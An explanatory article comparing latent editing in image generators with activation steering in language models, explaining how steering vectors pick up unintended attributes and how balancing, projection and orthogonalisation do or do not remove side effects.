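# What image latent editing teaches about the side effects of activation steering

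## What do latent editing and activation steering do?

Latent editing and activation steering change what a neural network produces without retraining it. Both add a vector (a list of numbers) to the numbers inside the network, which then continues from the changed values. Latent editing is used on image models, where adding the right vector to the internal code of a face makes the face smile. In activation steering, the vector is added while a language model writes, and the right one makes its answers shorter, warmer, or less likely to contain a refusal.

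Every such edit has a target, the attribute or behaviour that the person wants to change. An attribute is a property of an image that a person or a classifier can score, such as age or smiling. Any change in an attribute or behaviour other than the target is a side effect.

### Image generators and latent codes

A generator is the part of an image model that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. Each code gives one image. Research on editing developed around two kinds of model.

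*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains two networks together. The encoder takes an image and outputs a small region of code space, described by a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The decoder takes a random code from that region and rebuilds the image. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt image and keeps the encoder's regions close to a standard bell curve centred on zero. This second requirement packs the codes around the origin, so a random draw from the bell curve usually decodes to a plausible picture. The decoder is the generator, and the encoder makes it possible to edit a photograph by encoding it, changing the code and decoding the result.

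*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) describes the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's accuracy and adjusting the generator to raise the discriminator's error rate. In theory, training ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. A basic GAN has no encoder, so anyone who wants to edit a real photograph must first find a code from which the generator reproduces it.

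Nothing in either training procedure mentions smiles or spectacles. Even so, some straight lines through the space of codes correspond to changes that people recognise. This is what makes editing possible:

z' = z + αn

Here z is the original latent code and n is a latent direction, a vector that changes one attribute. The steering strength α adds the attribute when positive and removes it when negative. The generator is unchanged and receives z' instead of z. Newer image systems are often diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps. In these models, researchers add the direction to internal values during these steps.

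### Transformers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately.

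Each of these blocks adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector is a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. The total at one layer and one token position is an activation. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into probabilities for the next token.

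Activation steering adds one more term to that sum:

h' = h + αv

The activation is h, and the steering vector is v. Later layers take the running total as their input, so the added term persists unless one of them cancels it. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, for example, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) add their vectors at every token of the prompt and answer, at layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

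Latent editing and activation steering use the same formula, but they differ in ways that matter for side effects. A latent edit of a VAE or GAN happens once, before the generator runs. Steering usually happens at every token, and the model computes each new token from text that includes the steered ones, so the effect of a small shift can grow. The designers of a VAE or GAN choose the distribution of latent codes in advance, so anyone can calculate how unusual an edited code is, whereas researchers have to estimate the distribution of a language model's activations from samples.

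### How the two fields met

The arithmetic began with word vectors. Researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point whose nearest neighbour is "queen". *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) applied the same arithmetic to faces. Codes from single images gave unstable results, but averaging the codes of three images per concept worked. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, used a "smile vector" in an online service that automatically added smiles to pictures and removed them.

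Researchers then brought the idea back to language. The term "steering vector" comes from a line of research described in *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026). Using a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the researchers found vectors for positive and negative reviews, averaged each group, and added a multiple of the difference between the averages to the model's internal state. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that first appeared in an online post as "activation addition". The post cited the smile vector of image models as a forerunner, and the comparison between the two fields dates from that post.

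By October 2026 researchers could test the comparison inside a single network. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that produce text and images with the same weights. They added vectors from text while the model generated images, and vectors from images while it generated text. In UniAR, where transfer was strongest, text vectors had on average 84% of the effect on images that image vectors had, and image vectors had 74% of the effect on text that text vectors had. A vector for formal rather than colloquial language put the people in images in more formal clothes, but vectors for left and right hardly transferred. The experiment is good evidence that latent editing and activation steering are the same kind of operation, but it tested whether the intended change carries over, not whether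 side effects do.

### Two ways to find a direction

The commonest recipe is to subtract one average from another. Collect examples with the attribute and examples without it, record the internal vector for each, and take the difference between the means. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write it in a form that covers image and language models alike:

s = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0]

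C is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and E is the average. For faces, *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) used the labels of an existing photograph collection. For example, it subtracted the mean code of faces without bangs from the mean code of faces with them. For language models, researchers usually use contrast pairs, which are matched examples with and without a behaviour. Zeng and colleagues used 100 pairs per concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They note that contrast pairs are less common for images, partly because it is hard to make two pictures that differ in only one respect.

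The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups, including unwanted ones. This is why White's first smile vector also changed apparent gender.

The alternative is to train a linear classifier, which divides the space of codes with a flat boundary. Codes on one side give, for instance, faces with glasses, and codes on the other side give faces without. The latent direction is the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, because that is the shortest way across. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained five such classifiers, for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. Each was more than 95% accurate on about 6,000 faces with clear-cut scores. On all 480,000 random faces, including ambiguous ones, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. A flat boundary therefore separates these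 attributes fairly well, but less reliably for ambiguous faces.

The two methods can give different directions. If the two groups of codes form round clouds of equal size, the difference of means and the classifier's normal point the same way. If the clouds are stretched because some coordinates vary together, the best boundary tilts, which turns its normal away from the difference of means.

Other methods need no labelled examples. Some find the directions along which a generator's internal values vary most. Others use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

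### A side effect as a dot product

Let s_j be the score of behaviour j, and suppose that someone steers with v_i, the vector for behaviour i. The score s_j depends on the activation, and at any given activation there is one direction in which it rises fastest. Call this the readout direction r_j, with a length equal to the rate of the rise. (In calculus it is the gradient of the score.) For a small edit,

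change in behaviour j ≈ α (v_i · r_j)

The dot product v_i · r_j is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles. Under this approximation, an edit changes only its target when v_i · r_j is zero for every j other than i. The formula is exact if the score is a linear function of the activation. Otherwise r_j varies with the activation, and the approximation gets worse as α grows.

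Shen and colleagues assume a linear model in which an attribute's score is proportional to n · z, so the same direction both edits the attribute and reads it out. The effect of editing attribute i on attribute j then depends on n_i · n_j. They use this product to measure entanglement, where moving along one attribute's direction also changes another.

For language models, the two vectors generally come from different procedures. Ong and colleagues take v_i from contrasting prompts. For r_j, they train a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a behaviour's score from activations during unsteered text. They read the behaviour four or five layers after the layer they steer, so they also need a matrix W to estimate how a change at the steered layer affects the later one. Their forecast is then (Wv_i) · r_j.

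A probe only estimates the readout direction. It finds activations that correlate with a behaviour, whether or not they cause it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that information in a language model's activations can be readable without having any causal link to the output. Anyone relying on a probe for such information would predict side effects that never occur.

### The cross-effect matrix

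For several behaviours, we can collect these products in a cross-effect matrix, where the entry in row i and column j gives the effect of editing behaviour i on behaviour j.

Take an invented generator whose latent codes have three numbers. The directions for smile, age and glasses are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The readout directions are (1, 0, 0) for smile, (−0.3, 0.9, 0) for age and (0, 0.5, 0.8) for glasses. The nine dot products are:

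| Edit, at strength 1 | Change in smile | Change in age | Change in glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Age | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Glasses | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the other entries are side effects. Adding a smile makes the face look a little younger. Adding age also adds glasses, but adding glasses doesn't change age, so one attribute's effect on another can differ from the reverse effect. Only the glasses edit has no side effects. The three editing directions are orthogonal, but two still have side effects because the formula compares each direction with the other attributes' readouts, not with their editing directions.

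Nobody knows the true readout directions, so researchers fill in the table by experiment. Ong and colleagues study 67 behaviours. They steer at five strengths, have a second language model score the resulting text, and use the slope of score against strength as the table entry.

### Three kinds of failure

Entanglement is the failure shown by a non-zero entry off the matrix's diagonal. The edited image or text may be good but have an extra property that nobody asked for.

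Identity drift occurs when an edit makes the subject no longer look like the same individual. Shen and colleagues saw this when they pushed a gender edit too far. A face can keep its pose, age and glasses and still become someone else's, so a matrix with columns for only those attributes would miss the change.

General loss of quality means smeared or broken images, or text that repeats itself and becomes incoherent. The usual explanation is that the edit has moved the internal vector outside the range that occurs in normal operation. In the GANs that Shen and colleagues studied, each code is 512 numbers drawn from a bell curve, so fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given attribute's boundary. An edit with a large α easily goes further. White found a related problem in blending two images. In a space of 100 dimensions, nearly all random codes have a length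 close to 10, but the point halfway along a straight line between two of them has a length of about 7 and produces a weak image.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also lists entanglement and leaving the normal range as separate risks, both expected to grow with steering strength. To keep them apart, Ong and colleagues find the widest range of strengths at which the text shows no sign of degeneration, and stay within it when they measure side effects. Otherwise, incoherent text would score differently on almost any behaviour and fill the matrix with effects that have little to do with the vector's meaning. The range of strengths that steer text without degrading it can be narrow. When Zeng and colleagues steered text, the concept showed most clearly at a strength where fluency had dropped to about three quarters of its normal level.

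The failures overlap somewhat. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 bad images by hand, trained a classifier on them, and obtained a direction that repairs visual defects, so quality can be edited like other attributes. A single oversized step can also damage both identity and quality. The remedies differ, however. Lowering α brings the internal vector back towards its normal range, but it does not fix entanglement, because α scales the intended effect and the side effect equally. In the invented example, an age edit at half strength adds half as much age and half as much of the glasses.

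## Why do directions taken from examples carry other attributes?

Real groups of examples usually differ in more than the target attribute, so the difference between their averages includes those other differences too. White's 2016 smile vector is a clear example, because anyone can calculate from the published figures how much of another attribute it carries.

### The smile vector

White's labels came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as smiling, male and mouth open. When White's online service removed a smile, the face also gained masculine features. The cause was in the photographs, where women smile more often than men:

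| Share of all photographs | Men | Women | Mouth open | Mouth closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 36% | 12% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 12% | 40% |

Men are 17/48, or 35%, of the smiling faces and 25/52, or 48%, of the others. Suppose that attributes add linearly: a face's code is a common base, plus a vector u if the person is smiling, plus a vector m if the person is a man. Then the two averages are

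smiling: base + u + 0.35m

not smiling: base + 0.48m

The difference is u − 0.13m, so adding a smile also subtracts about an eighth of the male vector, and removing a smile adds an eighth. This shift is small at strength 1, but at strength 3 it is about 0.4 of the male vector.

Mouths are open in 36/48 (75%) of smiling faces and 12/52 (23%) of the others, so by the same calculation the raw smile vector contains about +0.52 of the open-mouth vector, much more than for gender. White noted that the link between smiling and gender is an accident of which photographs are in CelebA, while people really do tend to open their mouths when they smile, but the subtraction puts both links into the smile vector.

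White repaired both vectors by copying photographs from the scarcer combinations until the second attribute was equally common on both sides. If half the smiling faces and half the others are men, the averages are base + u + 0.5m and base + 0.5m, and subtracting one from the other cancels m. The copies add no information, but they give those photographs more weight in the averages, and the vector depends only on the averages. Judging by eye, White found that faces no longer became more masculine when White removed their smiles, and that the smile and the mouth could be adjusted separately.

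### The blur vector

White could not use balancing to correct a vector for blur. Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry pictures, and White hoped to sharpen them by subtracting this vector from each code before decoding it. White computed the vector using CelebA's label for blurry photographs. Subtracting it reduced the blur but also made the pictures brighter. White concluded that CelebA's labellers had marked dark photographs as blurry more often than light ones. Balancing the examples would have required a label for brightness, which CelebA doesn't have.

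White therefore made new examples by applying an ordinary blur filter to each photograph in a large set. The encoder turned the originals and the blurred copies into codes, and the difference between the average codes of the two sets gave a new vector. A photograph and its blurred copy show the same person in the same light, so subtracting the averages cancels everything except blur, including attributes that nobody has thought of. The new vector sharpened the pictures without brightening them.

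This repair needs a program that changes the target and nothing else. A blur filter does this for blur, but no such program exists for age or smiling. Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021), in *Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs*, relaxed this requirement. In their method, a user roughly edits a picture, for instance by pasting in part of another one. A network trained to recover latent codes converts the result into a code, from which the generator produces a coherent picture. The method needs one altered example and no labels, and its edits were more confined to the chosen part of the image than direct edits of the latent code. However, the generator redraws the whole picture, so anything it has learned to associate with the altered part can change too.

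### What balancing leaves behind

Examples can be balanced only for attributes that someone has labelled, and even labelled attributes can cause trouble. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) studied whether a smile detector reacts to attributes other than smiling, such as makeup or age. They needed edits that changed the makeup without changing the mouth. They trained a GAN on CelebA, collected 800 latent codes with each attribute and 800 without it, and used a linear classifier to find each direction. To keep other attributes out of the direction, they balanced the two sets of codes for smiling and for the "male" label.

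Balancing the smiling label kept expressions the same when Denton and colleagues aged the faces or added makeup. Balancing the "male" label was less effective, since the makeup direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. One likely reason is that equal numbers of men on both sides do not guarantee equal numbers of beards or equal hair lengths. Another is that the generator had learned from photographs in which makeup, hair and beards are correlated. Shen and colleagues also found such correlations in both the generator and the labels. This is a serious problem for an audit, because if the detector's output changes after a makeup edit that also removed a beard, the makeup may not be the cause. Denton and colleagues had checked the pictures only by eye, and they called for studies with human raters.

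Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran such a study in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They hired people online to score 5,000 random faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces photorealistic portraits, and fitted a linear model to the scores for each attribute. Then they generated 8,000 edited faces and had people score those too. Five people rated each image on each of eight scales, for a total of 520,000 ratings. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided automatic classifiers because a classifier trained on correlated attributes would have carried the correlations into the directions.

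Balakrishnan and colleagues' first hair-length direction made faces look more masculine as the hair got shorter. That effect disappeared when they removed the direction's overlap with the other attributes' directions. But lengthening the hair still often gave men a beard, even though facial hair was one of the attributes that people had scored. The researchers suggest that long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have beards. If so, a single straight direction cannot fit both men and faces overall, because long hair goes with having a beard among men but with having no beard across all faces, where long hair is more common among women.

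They also found that making a dark-skinned man's face look female tended to add earrings. They noticed this only after collecting half a million ratings, and earrings were not on the list of attributes to rate, so a cross-effect matrix would have had no column for earrings. Once somebody notices such an attribute, they can add it to the list for the next round of scoring.

### What differs between the two sides of a contrast pair

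Isolating an attribute seems easier in language models than in image models, because anyone can write two nearly identical texts. In the standard method, contrastive activation addition, the examples are often multiple-choice questions. One set tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. The model reads an offer of 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, with the options marked A and B, followed by one of the letters as the answer. The researcher records the activation at that letter, repeats this with the other letter, and subtracts one activation from the other.

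The question is the same on both sides, so its topic, length and tone cancel, just as the lighting cancelled in White's blurred photographs. The answer letter doesn't cancel. Suppose that the impatient answer is B in a share p of the pairs, and that letters and behaviour add linearly. The average difference is then

v + (2p − 1)(b − a)

where v is the vector for impatience, and b and a are what the two letters contribute. If p is 0.75, the steering vector contains half of the change from A to B, about as much as the raw smile vector contains of an open mouth. If p is 0.5, the letters cancel.

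When the examples are pairs of free-form answers, more unrelated differences have to cancel out across the pairs. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) lists topic, style, formatting and response length as differences that can end up in the vector. For example, polite answers are often longer than rude ones, so a politeness vector may also make answers longer.

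The choice of what to subtract also matters. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares vectors for Kantian answers and for a rival ethical theory, each built by contrast with neutral answers. Either vector could replace the other. The paper splits each vector into a shared part, which is half the sum of the two vectors, and a part specific to its theory, which is half their difference. For two vectors of length 1 whose cosine similarity is c (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles), the specific part has a squared length of (1 − c)/2. At a cosine of 0.9, that is only 5% of the vector's total. The rest is whatever separates both kinds of answer from neutral ones, which could be moral vocabulary in general.

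### Vectors that do nothing or work backwards

Researchers knew about the answer letters early on and balanced them. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) assigned the letters at random in 40 datasets, and did the same with "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. They built vectors for two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They used the slope of that preference against steering strength to measure how well the vector worked.

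The slopes varied widely from one question to the next. Some behaviours hardly responded, and in several datasets the vector shifted the behaviour in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. Because each diagonal entry in the cross-effect matrix is an average, it can be positive even when the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on many inputs.

The letters also still mattered after balancing. In one dataset the vector worked better when B stood for the behaviour, and in another when A did. Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias, and in some datasets it explained a large part of the variation between questions. The dot product from the previous section may explain this bias. Balancing removes the letters' contribution to the average, but the remaining vector can still overlap with the readout direction for preferring B to A. So a steering vector made from perfectly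 balanced examples can still have a side effect on the balanced attribute, as Denton's makeup direction did.

Tan and colleagues also found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The cause therefore lies largely in the behaviour or its examples rather than in the particular network.

### Two measurements that predict reliability

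Joschka Braun looked for that cause in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which expands on *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025). The experiments use Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 other questions to test it. Steering moved about a third of the test questions in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

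One predictor of steerability is how closely the example pairs agree in direction. Each pair gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. The more their directions vary, the more they cancel and the shorter the average is. In the most steerable datasets, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, which Braun found to be roughly true, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least. A typical difference therefore points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector even for the behaviours that steer best, and over 75 degrees away for the worst.

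The other predictor is how well the two sides separate. Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

which is the gap between the averages, measured in units of the spread around them. A high d′ means that the two groups hardly overlap. Both predictors had statistically significant correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

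*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it reports that the size of the difference between positive and negative activations did not predict steering quality across 50 behaviours. But that measure ignores the spread within each group. If the spread is large, the groups can overlap heavily even when their averages are far apart, and d′ would then be low.

More data of the same kind would not have helped, because most vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the examples, varying whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 with each other. No format was clearly better, and with every format, 29% to 43% of the questions moved the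 wrong way. Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single direction in the model, so better examples cannot fix their vectors. The results fit this explanation, but they are correlations from one 2023 model and one type of question.

### Confounds that look like a clean direction

Pairs can agree closely even when the vector carries an unintended attribute. If B were always the impatient answer, every pair difference would contain the same change of letter, so the pairs would agree more and the two sides would separate better. Braun's own results suggest the same. Adding an instruction to the examples raised agreement so much that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector, but the vectors steered no more reliably. The instructions probably added a similar difference to every pair.

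Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a steering vector that consisted almost entirely of a confound. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered that it follows, so it got every contradiction wrong and every other question right. They subtracted the average activation on the failures from the average on the successes, then added the resulting vector only on the questions the model had failed. Accuracy on those questions rose from zero to 100%.

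In the examples, success and failure coincided almost perfectly with the label in the answer. The vector had picked up that label, though it looked as if it had repaired the model's logic. When Yuan and Vlachos applied it to questions that the model had answered with 99.6% accuracy, accuracy fell to 40.4%, because the model reported contradictions that were not there. Tests on unrelated tasks would have missed this, because "contradiction" isn't a possible answer to a trivia question, so a push towards that word does no visible harm. As with the earrings, the side effect is visible only if someone measures the affected attribute.

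Yuan and Vlachos propose, among other repairs, balancing the successes and failures within each label and making examples in which the labels are swapped. These are White's two repairs in a new setting. Balancing carries over to language models almost unchanged. It still works only for attributes that someone has labelled, and Tan warns that it removes them from the average without making the vector reliable. Synthetic pairs carry over less well. A program can swap two labels or change an answer's formatting, and everything else will cancel when one example is subtracted from the other. But no program can make an answer more honest while keeping its words the same, so pairs for a behaviour like honesty always differ in something else too.

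Xenos and colleagues measured how much an unbalanced attribute in the examples weakens steering and how much of the loss could be recovered. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example instructions into five topics. One set of examples kept the natural mix of topics, while in another set of the same size, about 90% came from a single topic. They built each steering vector by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for the target concept. With the skewed examples, the vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the overrepresented topic, so that direction accounted for about 72% of their squared length. A language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it showed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The skew lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306.

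Removing the topic direction from the vectors brought the score back to 0.583, which fully reversed the damage but required topic labels. Xenos and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need labels for the topic. It compares the target's examples with those of the other concepts and keeps only the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target's examples vary more. This reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071, and the score reached 0.543.

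This method partly overcomes the limit that White met with brightness, because nobody has to name the unwanted attribute. It works when that attribute also varies among the examples of other concepts, as topic did here. If an attribute occurred only in the target's examples, the method would keep it as part of the target.

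## Does making directions orthogonal stop interference?

Xenos and colleagues repaired their skewed vectors by removing the part that pointed in the topic direction. This operation, called projection, leaves the repaired vector orthogonal (at right angles) to the topic direction. Image researchers had earlier used it to stop an age edit from changing gender. Projection works when the angle between two directions predicts how edits along them affect each other. The angle predicts this fairly well in one well-studied face generator, but in a newer generator and in language models, edits along orthogonal directions still have large side effects.

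### How InterFaceGAN measures entanglement

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at the two GANs from their earlier study of face editing. PGGAN was trained on celebrity photographs and passes the latent code only to its first layer. StyleGAN was trained on a more varied collection, and it converts the latent code into a second code, which it passes to every layer.

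They generated 500,000 faces from random codes, partly to get enough examples of glasses, which are rare in the celebrity photographs. They trained a classifier on CelebA's labels to score every face for smile, age, gender and glasses, and calculated the pose from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, which left out ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. They fitted the attribute's linear boundary to the codes of 70% of these faces and scaled its normal to length 1.

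They then compared three numbers for each pair of attributes: the correlation between the two scores in the real training photographs, the same correlation in the generated faces, and the cosine between the two boundary normals. In PGGAN all three were similar. Pose and smile were almost independent of the other attributes, while gender, age and glasses were strongly correlated with one another. Older men wear glasses more often in the photographs, and PGGAN reproduces that pattern in both its faces and its latent directions.

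Their linear model explains why the last two numbers agree. In it, the score of attribute i is

s_i = λ_i (n_i · z)

where z is the latent code, n_i is the normal, and λ_i is a positive number for how sensitive the score is. The coordinates of PGGAN's codes are independent and have a variance of 1, so the covariance of two scores is λ_1 λ_2 (n_1 · n_2). Dividing by the standard deviations, λ_1 and λ_2, leaves a correlation of n_1 · n_2, which is the cosine between the normals. The agreement is therefore evidence that the linear model describes PGGAN reasonably well.

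### What projection removes

To edit attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, Shen and colleagues replace n_1 with

n_1' = n_1 − (n_1 · n_2) n_2

The second term is the part of n_1 that lies along n_2. The dot product of n_1' with n_2 is n_1 · n_2 − (n_1 · n_2)(n_2 · n_2), which is zero because n_2 has length 1.

Suppose that n_1 · n_2 = 0.5 and that both sensitivities are 1. A unit step along n_1 raises attribute 1 by 1 and attribute 2 by 0.5. After projection, adding n_1' leaves attribute 2 unchanged and raises attribute 1 by n_1' · n_1 = 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. A larger strength restores the full effect on attribute 1, but it moves the code 1.15 units instead of 1. The required move grows as the directions get closer. At a cosine of 0.9, adding n_1' raises attribute 1 by only 0.19, and restoring the full effect takes a move of 2.3 units. Larger moves are more likely to take the code out of its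 normal range.

To protect several attributes at once, the same method subtracts the part of n_1 that lies in the space spanned by their directions. In the example images from PGGAN, ageing a face tended to make it male, but after projection the face kept its gender. Adding glasses changed both age and gender until Shen and colleagues projected out both directions. In one of these edits the hair blended into the background, so protecting the chosen attributes did not protect the rest of the picture.

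Projection removes the side effect exactly if scores are linear functions of the code and each boundary's normal is also the attribute's readout direction. The side effect on attribute 2 is the dot product of the edit with the readout direction r_2, but projection sets the dot product with n_2 to zero. This guarantees no side effect only if n_2 and r_2 are parallel. n_2 comes from a classifier trained to separate two groups of codes, and the best separating direction depends on how the codes are distributed as well as on how the generator turns them into images.

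### Orthogonal boundaries in StyleGAN

StyleGAN edits can be made in Z, the space of original random codes, or in W, the space of converted codes. W is less entangled. Shen and colleagues found that nearly all their boundary normals in W were already orthogonal to each other, so projection hardly changed them. They concluded that projection was not applicable in W.

The angle between two directions does not determine an edit's side effects. In W, an age edit that raised the age score by 0.54 also raised the glasses score by 0.20, over a third as much. This was smaller than the 0.32 rise in glasses in Z, but still a large side effect. Projection could separate age from glasses in Z, but it had nothing left to remove in W because the two directions were already nearly orthogonal.

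The cosines in W also no longer matched the correlations in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues suggest that codes in W have a more complicated distribution than those in Z, and that linear boundaries in W may be inaccurate. The linear model fits this explanation, because when the coordinates of the codes vary together, two scores can be correlated even if their normals are orthogonal. The derivation that worked for PGGAN then fails.

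### Effects that differ by direction

The figures for W come from a re-scoring test, in which Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 faces and ran the classifier on the results. This produces a small cross-effect matrix. For the three correlated attributes in PGGAN, it reads:

| Edit | Change in age | Change in gender (towards male) | Change in glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Gender | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
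| Glasses | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

A glasses edit raised the age score by 0.19, but an age edit raised the glasses score by only 0.08. The glasses edit even changed the gender score more than the glasses score.

Some of this asymmetry arises because the scores differ in sensitivity. In the linear model, editing attribute i changes attribute j by λ_j (n_i · n_j), so a less sensitive score changes less whichever attribute is edited. The diagonal shows that the glasses score is about half as sensitive as the age score. Dividing each side effect by the diagonal entry in its column gives 0.38 for glasses on age and 0.33 for age on glasses, close enough that a single angle between the two directions could account for both.

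After the same correction, the effect of a glasses edit on gender is 0.63 and the effect of a gender edit on glasses is 0.33. The linear model cannot account for this difference, because the dot product n_i · n_j is the same in either order and the two effects should therefore be equal.

The mismatch is worse when two effects have opposite signs. For example, if the editing directions are v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1), which are orthogonal, and the readout directions are r_1 = (1, −0.4) and r_2 = (0.5, 1), then editing attribute 1 changes attribute 2 by v_1 · r_2 = 0.5, while editing attribute 2 changes attribute 1 by v_2 · r_1 = −0.4. A cosine, a correlation or any other symmetric measure gives one number for the pair, which can't be positive for one edit and negative for the other, so a forecast of side effects needs two numbers per pair, one for each edit.

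### Orthogonal personality vectors

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested projection on language models. They built steering vectors for the Big Five, psychologists' standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Holding everything else fixed, they compared six versions of the vectors. The cosines in the table are for Llama:

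| Version | Treatment of the five vectors | Largest cosine left between two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Above 0.5 |
| Soft whitening | Reduces all overlaps together | 0.00 |
| Greedy orthogonalisation | Takes the vectors in order and removes each one's overlap with earlier ones | 0.00 |
| Selective orthogonalisation | Removes overlap only between pairs with a cosine above 0.5 | 0.47 |
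| Soft projection | Removes half the overlap between those pairs | 0.53 |
| Full orthogonalisation | Replaces the five vectors with the closest orthogonal set | 0.00 |

The steered models answered an interview version of a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5. The effect of a vector on a trait is the average rating when steering up minus the average when steering down, so the largest possible effect is 4 points. These are the results for Llama:

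| Trait steered | Baseline: effect on target | Baseline: largest side effect | Fully orthogonal: effect on target | Fully orthogonal: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
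| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

At baseline, the openness vector changed neuroticism more than openness. Full orthogonalisation reduced the largest side effect from 3.1 to 2.9 points on average, while the average effect on the target trait stayed at 3.1. Across all 20 pairs of different traits, the average side effect was 2.2 points with fully orthogonal vectors and 2.3 with soft projection, which left cosines of up to 0.53 between vectors.

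Steering openness up also raised conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lowered neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues interpret this as movement along a broader social axis. Making the vectors orthogonal to each other would not remove such an axis, because five orthogonal vectors can all have a cosine of 0.45 with the same sixth direction. If all five trait scores depend on that direction, steering with any one of the vectors will change all five scores.

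The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have contributed. If it tends to rate a friendly answer as conscientious too, its ratings will overstate the link between the two traits in the text. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human raters for faces because classifiers carry the same risk. Bhandari and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

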